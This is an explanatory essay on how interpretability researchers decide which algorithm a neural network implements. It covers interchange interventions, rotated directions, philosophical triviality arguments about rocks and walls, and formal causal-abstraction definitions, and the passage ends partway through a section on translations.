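# Which computation a neural network implements: how interpretability researchers choose the level of description and the variables

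## The question and the terms needed to state it

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic, so nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out that procedure by examining the network's internals. Researchers often conclude that a network "implements" some algorithm, meaning that causes and effects inside the network match the algorithm's steps. That conclusion depends on the level of description they choose, which is the level of detail at which they look at the network, and on which parts or patterns of activity they choose to stand for the quantities in the algorithm.

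### One task, two algorithms

Hierarchical equality is a puzzle about four items in two pairs. The answer is True if the items match within both pairs or within neither, and False otherwise. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, and (A, B, C, C) is False. The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of it in 1983, and it became a standard test of abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees pass it, but pigeons have not (Geiger, Harding and Icard 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). Neural networks can learn the task in a way that carries over to new items, which some theorists had argued was impossible, and the question is how they do it.

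One candidate is the pair-comparison algorithm, which checks whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then whether those two results are equal. Another is the first-item algorithm, which stores the first item and then computes the answer from it and the other three items in a single step. Both give the right answer to every input, so no test of the answers can tell them apart. They differ in their intermediate values, which are two yes-or-no facts about pairs in the first algorithm and the identity of a single item in the second. The question is which of them a trained network runs.

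The question makes sense only if a function and an algorithm are different things. A function pairs inputs with outputs and could be written out as a very large table. An algorithm is a series of steps that gets from the input to the output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, where they treat the task as a function and each algorithm as one hypothesis about how to solve it.

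### A network small enough to follow by hand

In a simple neural network, neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and usually replaces a negative total with zero. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each input.

The following network, adapted from one that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand, solves hierarchical equality for small whole numbers. Its inputs are x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, and its first layer has four neurons:

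- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the left pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both zero. If it does not, one of them is positive, and their sum, a = h₁ + h₂, is the size of the difference. Similarly, b = h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference in the right pair. The remaining layers compute y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)), and the network outputs True when y is zero. If both pairs match, a and b are zero, so y is zero. If neither pair matches, the subtracted term is larger than |a − b|, so y is again zero. If only one pair is mismatched, y is a hundredth of the difference, which is positive, so the network outputs False.

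### Causal models and interventions

To compare this arithmetic with an algorithm, researchers write both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In the pair-comparison algorithm, the variables between input and output are "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches". Researchers call such variables in a proposed algorithm high-level variables. In the network's causal model, the variables are activations and the rules are weighted sums.

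An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the rule that normally sets it. For example, in the input (1, 2, 3, 3), the left pair differs and the right pair matches, so the pair-comparison algorithm returns False. If a researcher sets "the left pair matches" to True, the algorithm returns True instead. Intervening on the network in the same way is harder because nobody knows in advance which activations correspond to "True". An interchange intervention avoids this problem by using a value from the network itself. While the network processes one input, the base, the researcher gives some part of it the value that the part takes on another input, the source.

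Suppose we hypothesize that h₁ and h₂ together encode whether the left pair matches. The base input is (1, 2, 3, 3), and the source input is (4, 4, 5, 6), whose left pair matches.

| Run | Inputs | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | False |
| Source | 4, 4, 5, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | False |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | True |

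The pair-comparison algorithm gives True under the corresponding swap, because it now has a match on both the left and the right. The network also outputs True. Both ordinary runs ended in False, so this answer cannot be a copy of either. Suppose instead that a researcher had assigned h₁ and h₂ to the variable of the first-item algorithm. Swapping the first item turns the base into (4, 2, 3, 3), whose answer is still False, so the network's True counts against that assignment.

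One swap is thin evidence, so researchers run many and report interchange intervention accuracy: the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's output under the matching swap. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still fall short on this score. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) contains a small example, a network that computes whether two inputs are both true. It is right on all four possible inputs. There are 16 ordered pairs of base and source for each of two high-level variables, which makes 32 swaps, and in six of them network and algorithm part ways. The score is 26 out of 32, or 81.25%. (The formal definition of implementation asks for agreement under every corresponding intervention.)

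### Directions

A low score can mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the researcher swapped the wrong thing. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the second case with another network that computes whether both inputs are true. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees, and it outputs True when their sum exceeds 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, neither of which is an input. Replacing the first neuron's value with its value from a run on (1, 1), 0.60, brings the sum to 1.54, so the network outputs False. An algorithm that stores the two inputs separately would output True after the corresponding swap.

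The two activations define a point on a plane, with one axis for each neuron. Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees gives that point the coordinates 0 and 1, which are the inputs. Swapping the value along the rotated axis gives True, the correct output. Each rotated axis is a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. The network represents each input quite cleanly, but along a direction that doesn't match any single neuron.

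Another reason to look at directions is that many neurons in large networks respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), calls this polysemanticity. A claim that such a neuron stands for one thing will often be wrong.

### Levels of description

Researchers also describe networks at levels other than neurons and directions. One is the attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text in transformers, the design behind most current language models. Another is the circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds the geometry of whole populations of neurons and the path that activity follows over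 time. The table gives a sample description at each of the main levels.

| Level | A description at that level |
|---|---|
| Weights | h₁ multiplies x₁ by 1 and x₂ by −1 |
| Neurons | h₁ is positive when x₁ is larger than x₂ |
| Directions | The sum h₁ + h₂ is the size of the left pair's difference |
| Attention heads and circuits | Two heads together let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text |
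| Algorithm steps | Compare each pair, then compare the results |
| Beliefs and goals | A thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70 |

The thermostat example comes from *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), which argues that some purposes require the level of description in the last row. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents a war may believe that one has begun or have one as its goal. Chalmers deliberately uses "belief" and "goal" in a thin sense that does not require the system to have a mind.

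Many researchers sort these descriptions into three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, it does addition, which is the right operation partly because the total should not depend on the order of the goods. At the algorithmic level, it might add digit by digit with carrying, and at the implementation level, it might use cogs or chips. For hierarchical equality, the function belongs to the computational level, while pair-comparison and first-item are competing accounts at the algorithmic level.

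The fit is looser for the rows in between. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place neurons, circuits and activation patching (another name for interchange interventions) at the implementation level. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also assigns much of the field's work to that level. Chalmers, by contrast, treats research on circuits as a main line of "algorithmic interpretability". The disagreement is partly about words, but it also arises because Marr's scheme distinguishes kinds of question without fixing the level of detail of the answer. An answer about implementation can refer to weights, neurons, directions or heads. Algorithms can also be described in more or less detail. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that stochastic gradient descent, a standard training procedure, is a family of algorithms,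 that its variant Adam is more specific, and that Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still. A researcher looking for "the algorithm" therefore still has to choose how specific a description to look for.

### Same variables, different level, and the reverse

Choosing a level of description is a separate decision from choosing variables, and an experiment by Geiger, Wu and colleagues makes it possible to examine each on its own. They trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality until it made no mistakes. Then they looked for high-level variables in it with distributed alignment search. This method trains a rotation of a layer's activations to maximise the network's agreement with a proposed algorithm when parts of the rotated activations are swapped between inputs. Guessing would give an agreement of about 0.5.

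Two researchers could look for the same variables, "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches", in the first layer of the same network and reach different conclusions because they chose different levels of description. One looks for the variables in groups of neurons. The best such assignment in the experiment scored 0.73, so this researcher would conclude that the network runs the pair-comparison algorithm approximately at best. The other looks along rotated directions, where the score reached 1.00 in a layer of 16 neurons, and would conclude that the network runs the algorithm exactly.

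Suppose both researchers now use rotated directions in that layer but disagree about the variables. The one who proposes the two facts about pairs scores 1.00, while the one who proposes the identity of the first item scores 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The experiment favours the first proposal here, but not every comparison is so clear. A third proposal, with "the left pair matches" as its only variable, scored 0.90 in the same setting and 0.99 in a wider network. A network that computes both facts also computes the left one, so a high score need not single out one set of variables. The scores are also the best of three attempts, measured on the same data used to learn the rotations. They depend on the layer too. In the third layer of the 16-neuron network, the pair-comparison score was only 0.50.

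### Why reading every weight does not help

Disputes like these about artificial networks mostly do not come from missing information. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that a researcher can record every weight and every activation, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. Neuroscientists do lack information, because they can record only a fraction of a brain's cells.

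With a complete record of the network, the two researchers who disagreed about neurons and directions could calculate the result of any swap. They still could not determine from the record alone which swap counts as changing "the left pair matches", because that label belongs to the algorithm and appears nowhere among the weights. The record also doesn't determine the level of description, since the researchers can rewrite it in rotated coordinates and back again without losing anything. A network's nonlinear rule acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to treat neurons as special. But the idea that networks store information in individual neurons is a hypothesis, and Sutter and colleagues list it beside two competing ones, that the information lies along arbitrary directions or in curved patterns.

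Millière and Buckner observe in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that one could in principle write out a language model as a single gigantic mathematical function, but that this would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a particular context. They use the term "re-description fallacy" for answering a question about causal organisation with "matrix multiplication" or "next-token prediction". These descriptions are true and complete, but they do not help to choose between pair-comparison and first-item.

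Researchers differ on what, other than more data, should guide the choice of level and variables. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) aims to carve networks "at their joints", which suggests that they have natural divisions to find, but it acknowledges that current methods of decomposition lack solid theoretical foundations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without asking which is the real level, and Williams and colleagues think the level that matters most depends largely on what researchers want to do. Hu and colleagues propose treating the level as a hypothesis. For instance, researchers who find a neuron that responds to some property should check whether the wider population still carries the computation without that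 neuron.

These positions are closer than they look, since a purpose can determine what needs explaining and evidence can still rule out a level of description that can't explain it. But each position assumes that only some mappings from network to algorithm are acceptable. Without that assumption, any pattern of activity could stand for any variable, and every system could count as implementing every algorithm. This is the triviality problem, which philosophers were debating decades before anyone looked for variables in a language model.

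## Thought experiments: does every physical system run every program?

The triviality problem comes from a debate about minds. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are states of a program, which something other than a brain could also run. By 1988 he had turned against this idea. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. So if running the right program were enough for having a mind, a rock would have one. Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof and answers it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

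### Putnam's rock

The programs in the proof are finite-state automata without inputs. Such an automaton has a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each one. A traffic light, for example, has three states and goes from green to amber to red and back to green. Under the definition Putnam seems to have had in mind, an object runs this automaton if there is a mapping from its physical states to the three colours that respects the rule. Being in a state that maps to green must always cause the object to enter one that maps to amber, and so on.

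Putnam's main premise, applied to a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, is that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock are always acting on it. Suppose s₁ is the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ is the set for the second minute, and so on. Given the premise, these sets do not overlap. We can then call the rock "green" whenever its state is in s₁, s₄ or s₇, "amber" when it is in s₂ or s₅, and "red" when it is in s₃ or s₆.

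| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| As a traffic light | green | amber | red | green | amber | red | green |
| As a two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

With these labels, the rock goes through the traffic light's states in the right order. The last row labels the same seven minutes to match Putnam's example, an automaton that alternates between two states. The method works for any automaton without inputs and any object that never repeats a physical state.

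Putnam accepted that we can't relabel a system's inputs and outputs as freely as its inner states. For automata with inputs and outputs, he therefore made the weaker claim that a system that produces the right outputs runs every automaton that would produce those outputs. Chalmers illustrates this with two automata. One outputs zero whatever it receives. The other receives a number, does a long calculation to find out whether it is prime, and outputs zero either way. If Putnam is right, anything that runs the first also runs the second. Likewise, anything that solves hierarchical equality would run both the pair-comparison algorithm and the first-item algorithm. The question of which one it runs would then have no answer, just as it would if the stronger claim about the rock were true.

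### Searle's wall

John Searle came to a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He said that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same structure as the program, and that a big enough wall would be running any program. Searle gave no proof, but Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, credits one to Jack Copeland, who published it in 1996. Putnam's proof labels total states of an object, whereas Copeland's labels parts of the object as a computer's memory registers and lets a register move from one part to another over time. Copeland disliked the result and concluded that the definition of running a program needed tightening.

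Searle thought that a tighter definition would probably block the result but would not help. A heart pumps blood whether or not anyone describes it that way, but a voltage is a 1 only because somebody treats it as a 1. In his view, people assign computations to physical systems rather than discover them there. This is separate from the triviality argument about the wall, which is that some choice of labels will always make the description true. Even if somebody has to choose the labels, the resulting description can still be false of the wall.

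If the triviality argument were sound, we could not explain a system's behavior by the algorithm it runs, as we commonly do. *Computation in Context* (2024) gives the example of a laptop that takes time proportional to n² to sort a list of n numbers. The explanation might be that it runs selection sort. A laptop running mergesort, a more efficient algorithm, would take time proportional to n log n. But if every laptop runs every sorting algorithm, neither algorithm can explain why this one is slow.

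### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers replies that the rock only appears to follow the automaton's rule. A system runs an automaton only if it would go from any given state to the right next state, however it had reached the first one. The rock fails this requirement even for the steps it actually took. It went from green to amber at 12:01, but if somebody had kicked it at that moment, it might have entered a physical state with no label. Putnam argued that each state of the rock determines the next one, given the conditions around it. But his argument also uses the conditions during the later minute, so the earlier state does not determine the later one by itself.

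The rock also fails to match the automaton in states that did not occur during the run. Suppose the traffic light has a fault state, flashing, from which it resets to red. Flashing did not occur between 12:00 and 12:07, so nothing in the rock corresponds to it or to the rule that flashing leads to red. Putnam matched the rock to a single run, which Chalmers calls a trace. The automaton's rules also cover runs that never take place. Interventions can test such rules because they put a system into states it would not otherwise enter.

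Putnam had already answered one objection of this type by arguing that statements about what would have happened depend on comparing possible worlds, and that such comparisons are too vague to define anything. Chalmers avoids the comparison by requiring the step to occur, by a law of nature, in all, or perhaps most, of the situations in which the system is in the state.

### A clock, a dial and a list

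This stronger definition is still too permissive, as Chalmers himself shows. We can add a clock and a dial to the object. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays in whatever position somebody puts it in, such as a mark on a rock. Under the following labels, the object counts as a traffic light with a fault state.

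| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | green | amber | red | green |
| Dial at 2 | flashing | red | green | amber |

Each label is followed, one column to the right, by the label the rule requires. So if somebody had set the dial to 2 at the start, the object would have gone from flashing to red. The same construction works for every automaton without inputs, provided the clock never runs out of states. Chalmers accepts this and attributes it to the simplicity of these automata. Without inputs, an automaton can only follow a single sequence of states that ends in a loop, or a few such sequences, and a clock and a dial can imitate that.

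Inputs allow the tracks to branch, and so a clock is no longer enough. But a list is. Suppose a system writes down every input it receives, so that each possible history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. Label each of those states with the state that the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. The labels never conflict, because no two histories share a physical state, and every "would have" statement about the automaton comes out true. If the outputs are right as well, the system counts as running the automaton. A device that always outputs zero, fitted with a list and a dial, therefore counts as testing for primes. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive and accepts that the definition has this consequence. (In 2012, Shagrir notes, he added a requirement that the list and the dial must have some causal connection to the outputs.)

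### States with parts

As a remedy, Chalmers settles on a different kind of automaton, the combinatorial state automaton. Its state is a row of separate values, each with its own rule for computing its next value from the old values and the inputs. To run one, a physical system needs a separate region for each value. The rules must also hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

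An automaton with two values that swap places at every step, so that (0, 1) becomes (1, 0), shows why this is harder to fake. With the list trick, each region of the system keeps its own list of inputs. If somebody changes the second region and leaves the first alone, the swap rule requires the first region's next value to change. It won't, whatever labels we choose, because what the first region does next depends only on its own list.

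One kind of fake implementation remains possible in principle. If every region records the complete state of every region at each step, labels are again available for every combination. But with three regions, each record triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and no real object could sustain that growth. Chalmers thinks that even a system that could would not really be running the automaton. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each rule, but admits that he does not know how to state that requirement precisely.

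He also worries that requiring separate regions is too strict. Computers with virtual memory move a value from place to place as space becomes free, but they surely still store it. The requirement would also exclude the rotated network described earlier, which holds its two inputs as two directions across the same pair of neurons. But some form of independence is still needed. If the values could be arbitrary groupings of the whole system's states, any system that ran the corresponding automaton without parts would also run the one with parts, and the list trick would work again.

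Shagrir separates strong triviality, on which every object runs every automaton, from weak triviality, on which every object runs some automaton. Chalmers accepts weak triviality, since even a rock runs an automaton with a single state, and Shagrir agrees that it is harmless. Every object also has a mass, and objects still differ in how much mass they have. Shagrir judges that Chalmers has invalidated the existing proofs of strong triviality, and that anyone who still thinks a rock runs every automaton needs a new proof.

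### Which states may share a label

The requirement about parts, however, limits only how a system divides into regions, not which physical states of a region may share a label. In *Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism* (2009), Peter Godfrey-Smith uses this gap to extend the triviality arguments. He argues that a description of a system's internal organisation either fits any complex system trivially or amounts to no more than a description of its behaviour. Each region of a real object can be in a vast number of slightly different physical states. If any of them may share a label, someone drawing up the mapping can group them, region by region, so that the object matches the required steps.

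To stop this, according to Shagrir, Godfrey-Smith requires states with the same label to be physically similar, though not necessarily identical. The rock fails that test because its states in minutes 1, 4 and 7 have nothing special in common apart from the label "green". Shagrir lists Mark Sprevak and Matthias Scheutz among those who also think Chalmers's definition still allows trivial implementations. Scheutz would take the groups of states from an established physical theory, such as electrical circuit theory, so that nobody could make them up to suit the automaton.

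Chalmers's answer to the argument about groups relies on a strict reading of his definition. Every physical state labelled 0 in one region must then behave correctly alongside every state labelled 0 or 1 in another region, which leaves little room for contrived groupings. Godfrey-Smith thought this requirement was too strong. An animal's parts change as it ages, and nobody would require it to work properly with one part as it was in youth and another as it was in old age. This objection is fair for animals but has less force for a system that does not change from one run to the next.

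The dispute over groups also matters outside philosophy. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping may be.

### AND or OR

Even if some restriction rules out the rock and wall examples, a milder problem remains, which philosophers call indeterminacy. A system's physics may fit a few different programs equally well. The standard example is a simple electrical device with two inputs and one output. The output is 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. Engineers usually read 5 volts as 1 and 0 volts as 0, but *Computation in Context* notes that some early computers used the opposite convention.

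| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading 5 V as 1 | Reading 5 V as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| 5, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 0, 5 | 0 | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Function | | AND | OR |

The device computes AND on the usual reading (it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1) and OR on the other (it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1).

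Grouping voltage levels differently can have the same effect without reversing the labels. Imagine a device with three voltage levels, whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If medium counts as 0 along with low, the device computes AND, because only two high inputs give a 1. If medium counts as 1 along with high, it computes OR, because only two low inputs give a 0. Under both groupings, higher voltages stand for 1 and the "would have" statements are all true.

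Relabelling does not let the two-level device compute every function. For example, no relabelling will make it test whether its inputs are equal, even if each wire gets its own convention. AND gives a 1 in one of the four rows of its truth table. Relabelling an input only reorders the rows, and relabelling the output swaps 1s and 0s, so the result always has either one 1 or three, while an equality test has two. The physics therefore rules out many functions but leaves a choice among the rest. Chalmers accepts this. He says that most systems run more than one automaton and that which of them people mention may depend on their purposes, but that whether each description is true is an objective matter.

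### Four restrictions and their critics

Philosophers have proposed many restrictions on the mapping, and the AND/OR device is a useful test of them because it is a much more ordinary computer than a rock.

The causal restriction has the most support. *Computation in Context* lists Chalmers, Ronald Chrisley, Andrew Melnyk and Scheutz as holding that the physical states must cause one another in the pattern the program lays down, and Copeland as holding a closely related view about counterfactuals, that is, what would have happened. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, attacks the counterfactual view. Bishop argues only that any open system runs the trace of a program over a limited time, which Chalmers had more or less granted. They disagree over whether a trace is enough. An older thought experiment by Tim Maudlin suggests why it might be. Blocking a connection in a part of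 someone's brain that was idle at the time would make many statements about what the brain would have done false, but it is hard to believe that it would change the person's experience. This puzzle about consciousness is much less of a problem for somebody who wants to know which algorithm a system runs, since the point of naming an algorithm is largely to say what the system would do with other inputs.

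Shagrir defends a representational restriction, and *Computation in Context* names Michael Rescorla and Sprevak as allies. On this view, a system implements a computation only if its physical states represent something, and a rock's do not. Shagrir's main argument starts from devices like the one in the table. If the causal facts fit both AND and OR, then what the voltages represent must determine which function the device computes. Chalmers objects that programs are defined by their form, without reference to meaning. The work of Geiger and colleagues on computational explanation contains a more practical objection. They hold that what an internal state represents depends partly on its causal role, and that the algorithm helps to identify the states that have such roles. A researcher who had to know what the states represent before identifying the algorithm would then be reasoning in a circle.

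Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski propose a mechanistic restriction, under which a system computes only if it is a mechanism whose parts are organised to compute. In Piccinini's version, computing must also be the system's function, as pumping is the heart's. Shagrir doubts that function separates computers from other things. Function also seems a poor guide for choosing between algorithms, because pair-comparison and first-item would serve the same function equally well.

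The remaining candidate, proposed by Godfrey-Smith, is the naturalness of the grouping. Chalmers had considered it in 1996 and put it aside because he saw no suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states. The proposal also requires physical similarity, which gives up some of the independence from physical detail that led many philosophers to value descriptions of programs.

| Restriction | Why Putnam's rock fails | Does it choose between AND and OR? |
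|---|---|---|
| Causal | In other conditions it would not have followed the rule | No, both readings fit the same causes and effects |
| Representational | Its states represent nothing | Yes, if it is already known what the voltages represent |
| Mechanistic | Its parts are not organised to compute | Only if the device's function fixes the reading |
| Naturalness | States with the same label are not alike | No, both ways of grouping three levels keep neighbours together |

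All four dispose of the rock, then, and the two that need the least prior knowledge of the system leave AND and OR tied.

Some philosophers have stopped looking for a single restriction. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats running a program as a basic concept that, like "cause" or "knowledge", can be clarified without being defined in other terms. That may be right about the concept, but it gives no way to settle a disputed case. *Computation in Context* instead accepts the triviality result. A pile of cards is 52 if one counts cards and 1 if one counts decks, but nobody concludes that counting is trivial. Similarly, a system runs a program only relative to a labelling scheme, and the choice of scheme needs good reasons, which may include what an investigator wants to explain.

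Geiger and colleagues extend the debate to artificial neural networks and take the causal side. They treat the separate values in Chalmers's automata as variables in a causal model, so whether a network runs an algorithm depends on how it responds to interventions. Piccinini, among others, denies that computational explanations are causal. Defenders of the causal approach still have to specify which mappings between network and algorithm are allowed, a problem Godfrey-Smith raised for Chalmers.

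## Formal definitions of when a network implements an algorithm

Chalmers required the causes and effects in a physical system to match those in the program. But a neural network usually has far more neurons than an algorithm has variables, so a definition also has to specify what counts as a match between them. The same problem comes up in other sciences. A litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, but physicists also describe it by its temperature and pressure. The molecular description and this simpler one can both be good causal models of the gas only if they give consistent predictions about the effects of heating it.

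### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turned this idea into a definition. Take a detailed causal model L and a simpler one H. One map, τ, takes a complete list of values for L's variables and returns a complete list for H's. Another map, ω, takes an intervention on L and returns an intervention on H. Then H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

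τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

Run(L, i) means the final values of all of L's variables after intervention i. We get the left side by intervening on the detailed model, running it and summarising the result. We get the right side by translating the intervention first, then running only the simple model. For the gas, we could speed up the molecules, follow every collision and work out the final temperature, or heat the gas in the simple model. If the answers always agree, we can reason with the simple model alone.

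The original definition compares probabilities. Geiger, Harding and Icard use the version above, which has no probabilities and suits a network that always produces the same activations for the same input.

Rubenstein and colleagues also put two conditions on ω. First, every intervention on H must correspond to at least one intervention on L, because otherwise H would make predictions about experiments that nobody could carry out. Second, ω must preserve order. Removing one of a room's two light bulbs is part of removing both, so in H the counterpart of removing one must be part of the counterpart of removing both. Someone can then add a second intervention to the first and track both in H.

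This definition does not require each variable of H to have its own place in L, so it is not enough to support the claim that a particular part of a network stands for "the left pair matches".

### Constructive abstraction

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern filled the gap in 2019 with constructive abstraction. Each variable in H corresponds to its own group of variables in L, and the groups don't overlap. A rule for each group converts its values into a value of the high-level variable. Some variables in L may belong to no group and have no counterpart in H. The groups and rules determine τ and ω, and H is a constructive abstraction of L if it is an exact transformation of L under these maps. The requirement that groups not overlap resembles Chalmers's requirement of a separate region for each value of an automaton.

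The hand-built network for hierarchical equality satisfies this definition and is small enough to check completely. Geiger, Harding and Icard specify it with three weight matrices. The table shows the weights each neuron applies to the previous layer. The second layer's neurons are k₁ to k₄, and as before a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄.

| Matrix | Neuron | Weights | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | h₁ | 1, −1, 0, 0 | max(0, x₁ − x₂) |
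| First | h₂ | −1, 1, 0, 0 | max(0, x₂ − x₁) |
| First | h₃ | 0, 0, 1, −1 | max(0, x₃ − x₄) |
| First | h₄ | 0, 0, −1, 1 | max(0, x₄ − x₃) |
| Second | k₁ | 1, 1, −1, −1 | max(0, a − b) |
| Second | k₂ | −1, −1, 1, 1 | max(0, b − a) |
| Second | k₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | a |
| Second | k₄ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | b |
| Third | y | 1, 1, −0.99, −0.99 | max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄) |

The network outputs True when y is zero, so the last two weights must have the right sign and size. If they were +0.99, an input with two mismatched pairs would give y = 1.98, and the network would wrongly output False. If they were −1, a single mismatched pair would give 1 − 1 = 0, and the network would output True for every input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of the network, whose output formula also subtracts the two differences after multiplying them by a number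 slightly below 1.

To compare the network with the pair-comparison algorithm, we assign h₁ and h₂ to the variable "the left pair matches" and count it as True when h₁ = h₂. We treat h₃ and h₄ the same way for the right pair, assign y to the answer, and ignore k₁ to k₄. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, a and b are also 0 or 1, so there are four cases.

| Left pair | Right pair | a, b | k₁ to k₄ | y | Network | Algorithm |
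|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | True | True |
| Differs | Matches | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | False | False |
| Matches | Differs | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | False | False |
| Differs | Differs | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | True | True |

The input (0, 1, 1, 1) belongs in the second row. If a researcher sets "the right pair matches" to False in the algorithm, neither pair matches and the answer changes to True. The corresponding intervention on the network sets h₃ and h₄ to values that a mismatched pair would produce, such as 1 and 0. Then b equals 1, as in the fourth row, and the network outputs True. The other mismatched pattern, 0 and 1, has the same effect because it also makes b equal to 1.

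Every other intervention on the two pair variables also leads to one of these four rows, because the later layers depend on h₁ to h₄ only through a and b. The algorithm is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network. For their larger network, which compares three shapes instead of two numbers, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues did the check by computer. With 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two, and the network and the algorithm agreed on all of them.

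However, the rule that equal values of h₁ and h₂ mean a match cannot apply to every pair of values. In ordinary runs at least one of them is zero, so they are equal only when both are zero. If a researcher forced both to 5, the rule would label this a match, but a would be 10 and the later layers would respond as they do to a mismatch. The definition avoids this by allowing a rule to leave some values unlabeled. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider only interventions that use values the network reaches on some input, so a successful check does not establish how the network behaves with activations outside that range.

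*Causal Abstraction* also proves that any constructive abstraction can be broken into three steps. In this network, the first step removes k₁ through k₄, the second merges h₁ and h₂ into one variable and h₃ and h₄ into another, and the third merges the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "differs".

If we keep dropping variables until only the inputs and the output remain, we get a one-step model that just computes the answer, and it is also a constructive abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues similarly give three correct models of bubble sort, a method that passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. One model includes every comparison, another only the list after each pass, and the third only the unsorted and sorted lists. We can use the definition to check whether a proposed algorithm fits at a given level of description, but not to choose the level.

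### Translation into new variables

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. In the earlier example, two neurons hold two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so no grouping of the neurons separates the inputs. Translation solves this by changing to new variables before grouping them.

A translation is an invertible function from complete settings of one model's variables to complete settings of a new set of variables. For neural networks, it is also called an alignment map. Because it is invertible, the new model contains all the information in the old one. The translation and the old model's rules determine the new model's rules, which convert the new values into old ones, apply the old rules, and convert the results back.

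Setting one of the new variables usually requires a more complicated change to the old ones. Suppose a variable's rule gives 372. If we set its tens digit to 5, we get 352, and the old rule still determines the hundreds and units digits. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the term "interventional" for an operation like this, which edits a rule instead of replacing it with a constant.

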